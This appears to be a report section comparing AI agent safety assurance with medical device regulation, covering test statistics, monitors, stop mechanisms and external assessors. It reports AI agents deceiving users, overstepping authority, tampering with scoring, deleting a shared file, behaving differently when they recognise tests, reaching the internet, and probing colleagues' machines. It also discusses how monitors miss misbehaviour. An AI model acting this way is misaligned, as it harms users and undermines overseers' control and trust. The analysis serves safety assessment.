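Deliberate attacks make probability even harder to estimate because an attacker, unlike a worn cable, can choose the most damaging moment and keep trying until something works. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, includes contests in which people try to make AI models break their rules. In the November 2026 contest, 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 24 models, and 11.4 per cent against the least resistant.

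A rate of 0.3 per cent sounds low, but an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would succeed at least once with this probability:

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

The risk from attacks on an agent depends on how many attempts people make, and they will probably make more if the agent can spend money than if it can only book physiotherapy. A manufacturer can look up how often a switch fails, but a developer has no comparable source for estimating how determined future attackers will be.

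Developers often respond by focusing on severity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what it calls systemic risks, a term that combines categories from EU and Californian law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the threshold is a foreseeable incident causing more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage.

This is a sensible way to choose which dangers need the most attention, but a device manufacturer's hazard analysis covers much smaller harms, down to bruises. In an earlier example, a fleet of 10,000 hip robots caused about one fall a day, and even if every fall were fatal, no single incident would reach the threshold. A developer that wants to know whether its agent is safe for a patient needs another analysis with a much lower threshold.

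Published analyses of general-purpose AI also concentrate on catastrophes. The case study by Feakins and colleagues sets out a basic safety argument and risk assessment for two hazardous events. One involves capabilities that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. The study covers frontier AI systems in general, not a particular agent with a fixed set of tools.

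Weapons assistance and deceptive alignment need different treatment. Weapons assistance has a recognisable route to harm, in which a person asks for help, gets past the safeguards, obtains materials and attacks someone. An analyst can look for a barrier at each step, even without a reliable probability for the whole sequence. Deceptive alignment is closer to a hidden cause of many possible harms, and it would also undermine the evidence that the model is safe. An engineer assessing such a cause in a medical device would want to know what action it leads to, who gets hurt, and what would stop it.

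METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a more practical starting point for agents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, collected the incidents from three sources, including 18 from its own capability tests. In 25 of the incidents, the agent went beyond its authority and deceived someone. In five, it took active steps that might have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

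A clinic could check whether each type of incident in this catalogue could happen with its booking agent, much as FDA reviewers compare a new infusion pump's safety argument with reports about older pumps. The clinic could not use the catalogue to calculate the probability of an incident, because nobody knows how many agent runs took place in the same period or how many incidents went unnoticed, and METR left out many of the cheating attempts it found in its own tests.

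Listing hazards is therefore useful for any agent. An analyst can estimate the severity and probability of harm from the booking agent because its errors reach patients through a few steps that the clinic can observe and count. For the general assistant, an analyst can often describe how severe a harm would be, but any estimate of its probability is mostly a guess.

### Measuring consistency and cheating

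Test evidence for general-purpose models is plentiful, and some of it is good. Kelly and colleagues (2026), a team at Google, tested 18 models for *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had already answered wrongly. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to answer consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

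The drop from 97 to 86 per cent under the stricter rule means that the models answered many questions correctly on some tries or wordings and wrongly on others. If a model always failed the same 3 per cent of questions and always passed the rest, its score would stay at 97 per cent. Random sampling can cause this inconsistency, and so can sensitivity to small changes in the input, as in the toy controller.

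An agent that performs many steps can fail often even if each step usually succeeds. If each of five independent steps has a 97 per cent chance of success, the agent completes all five about 86 per cent of the time (0.97⁵). The clinic should therefore test whether its agent handles the same request correctly every time, including when a patient misspells it.

Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the tests, cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

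The company ran each of 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, so the results are useful to a company choosing a model for an agent. They also show that test evidence for one model can't be assumed to hold for another, even from the same developer. Gray Swan lists Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon six days apart, yet Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 per cent of runs and Neon in 8.0 per cent. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which serves the same purpose as the FDA's advice to keep test data away from a device's developers.

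### Why a test score is not an incident rate

The 0.8 per cent rate of cheating cannot be applied directly to everyday use, because real tasks may not offer the same opportunities to cheat as the scenarios, in the same proportions. If they did, and people gave GPT-6.2 Astra a million tasks a day, it would cheat on 8,000 of them.

An incident rate for a given group of users would need three quantities for each kind of task i:

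incident rate = Σ wᵢ · cᵢ · hᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of real tasks of that kind, cᵢ is how often the agent cheats in them, and hᵢ is the probability that the cheating harms someone. Gray Swan measures cheating in its own scenarios and averages the results, giving each scenario a weight of 1/25. It doesn't measure how often real users assign similar tasks or how the cheating would harm them.

The weight given to each scenario can greatly change the estimated rate of cheating. Suppose an agent cheats in 20 per cent of runs of the file-deletion scenario and never in the other 24. With equal weights, its average is 20/25, or 0.8 per cent. A company that uses the agent to clean up shared files in half its tasks might see cheating in 10 per cent of all its tasks. The clinic's booking agent can't delete shared files, so the clinic would see no cheating of this kind, but it might see other kinds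 that none of the 25 scenarios contains.

The exam results have the same limitation, and many wrong answers harm nobody. Kelly and colleagues found that 73 per cent of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, which hardly matter to an agent that reads text messages but could matter a great deal to a robot with a camera. They also chose questions because models had failed similar ones, so the questions help find weaknesses but do not represent everyday use.

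Measured cheating can also be too low because testers miss some of it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used software to search old test records for cheating, and people checked each case that NIST reported. NIST warned that the software might still have missed some cases, and that its figures reflect what the software detected, not any model's true behaviour. Cheating can also inflate a capability score, for instance when an agent finds the answer in information it would not have in real use.

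Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to read the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions in its tests, and likewise treats its results as lower bounds. It counts actions as cheating if they go outside the permitted scope or the rules explicitly forbid them. This definition differs somewhat from Gray Swan's, so their rates are not directly comparable. Whether a measured force of 170 newtons exceeds a limit of 150 newtons does not depend on who reads the sensor.

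The harm per case of cheating can also vary. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI warned the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant. More capable models may find methods that cause more damage and are harder to detect, so a newer model with half the cheating rate could cause more harm in total. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests a link between cheating on minor tasks and worse behaviour when more is at stake. The link is plausible, but an average over ordinary tasks can't establish how strong it is.

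The clinic can get a usable upper bound on its own agent's failure rate. If it draws 3,000 messages at random from those its patients send, and the agent handles all of them properly, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one failure in 1,000 messages. The messages must come from many patients, the model and its tools must stay the same, and someone must define in advance what counts as a failure. The general assistant's developer can also freeze its model, but it has no stable set of tasks to sample from.

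### When a model recognises a test

A language model's input can contain clues that the model is being tested. The company in the scenario may have an obviously invented name, the inbox may contain only the five emails needed for the task, and a password may be conveniently left in an open file. If the model's behaviour depends on such clues, the test measures how the model behaves in tests rather than in actual use.

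A model can behave more carefully in tests than in real use without intending to deceive. If it was rewarded during training for careful behaviour in settings that looked like tests, it may have learned to behave carefully in such settings. More testing of the same kind doesn't help. If an agent misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of tasks that look artificial and 5 per cent of tasks that look real, a million artificial tasks will measure the 0.1 per cent rate very precisely but won't reveal the 5 per cent rate.

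Similarly, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the laboratory emissions test and cut pollution properly only during it. Engineers had written that rule into the code, where investigators could find it, but a rule that a network learns in training is spread over its parameters, and nobody can simply look it up.

Models have for some time been able to recognize when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell whether transcripts of conversations and agent tasks came from tests or real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. Current models are much more capable and probably do better.

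Recognising a test can also change what a model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's models covertly broke rules less often when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. Experiments that altered the reasoning indicated that this awareness was part of the cause. A low rate of misbehaviour in a recognisable test may therefore underestimate misbehaviour in actual use.

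Test evidence may also be too pessimistic about how an agent will behave in use. In AISI's cybersecurity exercises, described by The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in its reasoning and then carried them out anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own actions as acceptable exceptions. The exercises alone don't show whether a model would take fewer liberties in a hospital's computer system or the same ones.

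Testers can reduce the problem by using material from real work. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI replays records of earlier sessions with Codex, its programming agent, to measure how a new model tends to behave before letting staff use it. Such records contain fewer signs of a test because nobody wrote them as one. But a replay becomes unrealistic as soon as the new model does something the old one didn't, because the recorded files and people can't react. The hip robot's manufacturer had the same difficulty with recorded lifts.

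The clinic can go further by having the booking agent draft replies to patients' messages without sending them, while a receptionist keeps answering the patients. The agent receives the same messages as in real use, at the same time and in the same form, so the trial closely resembles the job. A general assistant is much harder to test this way. If its draft email to an insurer is never sent, the insurer never replies, and the test ends before the assistant has to decide what to do next.

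## General-purpose AI agents: updates, monitors and outside review

The clinic's test results apply to only one version of its booking agent. The model's developer may replace the model within months, and anyone on the clinic's staff can rewrite the agent's instructions in a minute. The clinic could manage these changes with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), as medical device manufacturers do. A booking program isn't a medical device, so the clinic wouldn't need anyone to authorise the plan and would be following it voluntarily.

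### A change plan for the booking agent

Five parts of the agent can change separately. The weights are the model's parameters. The instructions are the text the clinic gives the model before every conversation. The tools are the programs the agent can use, and the memory is what it stores between conversations. The permissions determine what it may do without a person's approval.

| Part | Planned change | Limit the clinic can set in advance |
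|---|---|---|
| Weights | Move to the developer's next model | Misses no more than one urgent symptom in 50 |
| Instructions | Offer the earliest free appointment first | Makes no more than one booking error in 1,000 |
| Tools | Read a second clinic's calendar | Cannot write to that calendar |
| Memory | Keep each patient's preferred days for a year | Stores no other information, and deletes it on time |
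| Permissions | Cancel appointments without a receptionist's approval | No more than ten cancellations a day, and no more than one wrong cancellation in 1,000 |

An ordinary program can enforce the limits on tools and memory exactly, but checking the limits on errors requires a sample of messages. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new model misses no more than one urgent symptom in 50, the clinic needs about 150 messages that mention an urgent symptom, and the model must catch every one. In the earlier example, only one reply in 500 mentioned an urgent symptom, so the clinic would have to search about 75,000 old replies. It could write artificial messages instead, but a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

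Changes can also affect one another. An agent that remembers that a patient likes Fridays might keep offering her Fridays after the clinic has told it to offer the earliest appointment. If each of the five parts has an old and a new version, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible agents. The clinic has to test each one it puts into use, but not all 32.

The clinic must also control when the model's weights change. If the clinic uses the model over the internet, the developer could replace it overnight. The clinic should therefore choose a service that offers fixed versions, and switch versions only after running its own tests. If the developer retires the old version before a new one has passed, the receptionist will have to book appointments by hand until one does.

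### When the new model can do more

Under the FDA's guidance, a planned change must keep the device within its intended use. This condition suits the hip robot, because an arm with a new lifting network still only lifts people. But a new general-purpose model may be able to use the same tools for tasks that the old model couldn't perform.

Suppose the general assistant is allowed to run programs on the patient's computer. The old model could write short scripts to tidy her files, while the new one can also find security flaws in other people's systems. Letting the assistant run programs is now much riskier, even though its tools and permissions are unchanged and "helping people with everyday tasks" still describes what it does.

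The clinic's acceptance limits would not reveal this, because they show only that the new model does the old job at least as well and include no tasks that the old model could not attempt. The manufacturer of an intensive-care alarm can at least choose not to advertise a new ability, but users of a general assistant will discover its new abilities by asking.

AI developers deal with this by setting upper thresholds for ability, whereas a device's acceptance limit is normally a minimum, such as the share of emergencies an alarm must detect. OpenAI sorts models into tiers by how much harm their abilities could enable, so a model can need further review because it performs too well. The highest cybersecurity tier includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule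 this out, even without direct evidence.

Showing that a model stays below a capability limit is harder than showing that it meets a minimum, because a low score may mean only that the testers didn't draw out the model's full ability. OpenAI treats a single capability test as a lower bound, since better tools and prompting may reveal more capability. Adding a tool to an unchanged model can therefore invalidate an earlier assessment.

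### What developers have to do when a model changes

Repeated testing is a common part of developers' safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists timetables for evaluating models before release, during training and after release, along with conditions for halting development. OpenAI also documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions, which an engineer would call defeaters, could undermine that justification.

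The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific about changes. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. According to Blockport, developers review their reports on each model every six months and revise them after further training or new integrations. Including new integrations is useful because it covers a model that gains access to email or payments while its weights stay the same.

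Unlike a PCCP, neither system includes advance approval by a regulator. Developers send their model reports to the EU's AI Office, but they do not need its approval to release a model. The AI Act does, however, let the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act also requires frontier developers to have a safety policy, according to Fortune (2026), although OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is voluntary.

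OpenAI's freedom to set its own thresholds became important in August 2026, when the company reported preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet its framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI has promised to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. It paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and began rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

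The pause suggests that internal policies can place a real burden on a developer. But a device manufacturer generally has to file a new submission to change its acceptance limits, whereas OpenAI can revise its thresholds just as one of its models approaches them. The new thresholds may well be stricter, but OpenAI decides whether they are strict enough.

### Limits that an ordinary program can check

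Some limits on an agent are as easy to check as the force of the home robot's grip. The model only outputs a request, such as "pay €80 to this shop", and a separate program carries it out. That program can first check the request against a fixed rule.

| Limit | What the program checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | This month's payments plus the new one come to no more than €200 | The agent buys the wrong equipment for €150 |
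| File permissions | The file is in a folder that the agent may change | The agent damages a file in that folder |
| Network access | The address is on an approved list | The agent sends private information to an approved address |
| Approval before irreversible actions | A person has confirmed this payment, deletion or message | The person confirms it without reading |

An engineer can test the spending cap at €199 and €201. The cap works the same way after an update to the model's weights, so it is one of the few safeguards whose test results stay largely valid. Like the force limiter, it does not prevent harm below the limit.

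These limits work only on the routes they cover. A cap on card payments doesn't limit an agent's total spending if the agent can also order goods on account. OpenAI's models reached the internet in July through an internal service that they had permission to use. A more capable model may find routes that the engineers missed, so an update is a reason to look for such routes again, even if the rules haven't changed.

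After that incident, OpenAI tightened network access, permissions and the isolation of its research systems, eWeek reported. Training now takes place offline, and a monitor automatically stops the work if it detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞. A program can recognise contact with an outside address without understanding why the model made it.

A program can verify that the patient pressed "yes", but someone has to decide which actions require her approval. "Send email" could mean thanking a neighbour or accepting a surgeon's offer to cancel an operation. If the assistant asks about every email, she may soon approve them by habit. Asking only about important emails requires judging which ones are important, and a fixed rule will often get this wrong.

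### Monitors that judge meaning or intent

That judgement usually requires a second learned model to check the agent's requests, and sometimes its written reasoning, for signs of harm. Like the camera-based monitors for robots, this model has its own error rate and can miss the same problems as the agent.

Published measurements vary with what the monitor looks for. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested learned filters that block dangerous questions and answers, mainly about chemical weapons. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to defeat the model's safeguards from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points.

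While the filters screened conversations, the monitor in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) checked agents for cheating at programming tasks. It caught 95 per cent of the cheating when given access to the agent's reasoning, but only 60 per cent when given just the actions. Both studies used much weaker models than today's, so a clinic couldn't apply their figures to its own agent.

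OpenAI later tested a new monitor for long-running agents by replaying a small set of cases from internal use in which a model had pursued misaligned actions. The monitor caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines. Another assessor might well have rated that as more severe. Replaying known failures also can't measure how often a monitor raises false alarms in normal work.

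False alarms can outnumber real ones because most of what an agent does is harmless. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. If its monitor catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.4 per cent of the rest, it would raise about 4,095 alarms a day, of which 95 would be genuine. Checking them all at two minutes each would take people about 136 hours a day.

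The company could raise the alarm threshold or use another model to sort the alarms, but either step may discard some of the 95. It could also use a simple rule to limit the learned monitor to actions with large consequences, such as payments above €50.

Reading an agent's reasoning helps only while it reveals what the agent is doing. OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control covers models so stealthy that people can't reliably detect evasion by monitoring them or their reasoning. If a model reached that tier, its developer would have to rely more on limits that don't require the monitor to understand the model.

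### How fast a developer can stop an agent

*Control Room* describes OpenAI's closest equivalent to an emergency stop, a central system that connects all the research jobs in which models produce output, including those that train or test agents. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job, whether that decision comes from a person or an automatic rule. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself.

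Good machine stops also work this way, so a broken wire halts the machine instead of disabling the button. A fault in Control Room can therefore interrupt harmless research, but that risk is reasonable when the alternative is to leave powerful models running with no way to stop them.

Ding and colleagues' humanoid needed at most about 1.1 seconds to stop after someone crossed its light curtain. A stop that took 35 seconds would be useless for a robot arm. Whether that delay is acceptable for a software agent depends on what the agent can do in that time. An agent that issues one request a second could issue 35 more after the halt order.

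Those 35 seconds also begin only once the decision to stop has been made. The light curtain detects a person and triggers the stop automatically, but many alerts about an agent need someone to read them first. If that takes ten minutes, the agent can issue 635 requests before it stops. Automatic stops avoid this wait when the trigger is easy to check, such as contact with the internet.

A stopping time also doesn't measure how often the stop fails. That failure rate would be harder to estimate for Control Room than for a robot's stop, because Control Room depends on software and networks across a whole company.

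### A safe state for a half-finished task

Stopping the model's output doesn't undo the actions it has already taken. Suppose the general assistant is changing the patient's physiotherapist, and someone stops it after it has cancelled her old appointments and written to her insurer but before it has booked new ones. The software can do no more harm, but she is left without physiotherapy and doesn't know it. A similar problem arises if someone stops the robot when it has lifted the woman halfway out of her chair.

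The assistant may also have started other programs. If it set up a script on her computer that sends the insurer a reminder every hour, halting the model's output won't stop the script. The stop therefore has to end everything the assistant started, or at least remove the permissions those programs use.

Developers can make a safe state easier to reach by choosing the order of steps. The assistant should book the new physiotherapist before cancelling the old one, so that if it is stopped in between, she has two appointments instead of none. Database engineers use a stricter version, in which a group of changes takes effect only once all of them are ready. That works for the records in one clinic's calendar, but not for a task that involves an insurer, a shop and two physiotherapists, each with their own systems.

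For messages, the safest method is to delay them. An outgoing email can wait in a queue, where a halt order can still catch it. The minimum wait follows the same logic as the distance between a light curtain and a robot:

holding time ≥ detection time + decision time + stopping time

If a monitor takes 20 seconds to raise an alarm, a person takes five minutes to decide, and the stop takes 35 seconds, the queue has to hold each email for about six minutes. Few patients would notice that delay in a letter to an insurer, but it would be much more awkward in a live conversation.

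When an agent is stopped partway through a task, somebody must finish or reverse it. The agent is a poor choice, since people may have stopped it because they don't trust its judgement. A person can take over if the system has kept a list of completed and pending steps that the agent can't alter. Without that list, they would have to reconstruct the task from emails and bank statements.

The booking agent has a much simpler fallback. The clinic can withdraw the agent's access to the calendar, forward all new messages to the receptionist, and send patients a fixed reply with the clinic's telephone number. The reply should say whom to call about urgent symptoms, since a message about a swollen leg could go unread until morning if the agent is stopped at night. An engineer could verify all of this in advance. The general assistant has no comparable procedure, because the safe way to stop partway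 through a task depends on the task.

### Who can block a release

A notified body can keep a learned safety function off the EU market by refusing a certificate, and the FDA can refuse to authorise a medical device. Outside assessors now also work inside AI companies, but the published terms of their work give them no power to block a release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

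The assessors can investigate and publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started to give a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

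OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo's six assessors will spend four months at OpenAI, examining among other things whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

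| Reviewer | Can block sale or release | Who publishes | What the company can keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Yes, for products that need its certificate | Usually nobody publishes the full assessment | Most of the technical file |
| FDA | Yes, for devices that need authorisation | The FDA publishes summaries | Trade secrets and other confidential data |
| METR at Anthropic | No | METR | Certain sensitive information |
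| Apollo Research at OpenAI | No | Apollo Research | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No | Transluce | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally |

The main difference is therefore official reviewers' ability to see confidential material and act on it, rather than secrecy itself. The public sees little of a notified body's file, and the summaries of radiology change plans left out much of what a hospital would want to know. The FDA, however, can withhold authorisation if a manufacturer doesn't provide data the agency needs. If OpenAI refuses Transluce's request for more access, Transluce can report the refusal, but OpenAI can still release the model.

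### Redaction and access in practice

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

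Readers thus know that much of the argument is missing, but they still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR said often had several plausible interpretations. Redaction was a much smaller problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report omitted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

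Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have authority over the company. This doesn't help the public judge a model before release, because Transluce can't publish results about models that are still internal.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction on Apollo, which may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

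Critics object that these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce does not describe its access as employee-like. The criticism is fair if the terms are judged against Altman's promise, but the assessors will still see internal tests and training records that outsiders rarely get.

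Such access matters more for AI models than for most devices, because a model can do damage before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use. A tester who receives only the final model can't check the monitors' coverage.

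Some AI assessors are more financially independent of the companies they assess than the notified bodies that review machinery. Manufacturers pay notified bodies for their assessments, while Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic likewise wants evaluators that hold no equity in the company. But OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides what they may see, so Transluce depends on OpenAI's goodwill for any later, deeper assessment.

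OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because early publication would help attackers. It is harder to justify when the finding is that a model already in use deceives its users, since they could protect themselves if they knew.

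Notified bodies have to meet legal standards of competence, but a similar system for AI assessors is only beginning to develop. Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. OpenAI has endorsed mandatory national safety requirements and two California bills, one on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. Even with qualified auditors, lawmakers would have to decide whether a developer may release a model that fails its audit.
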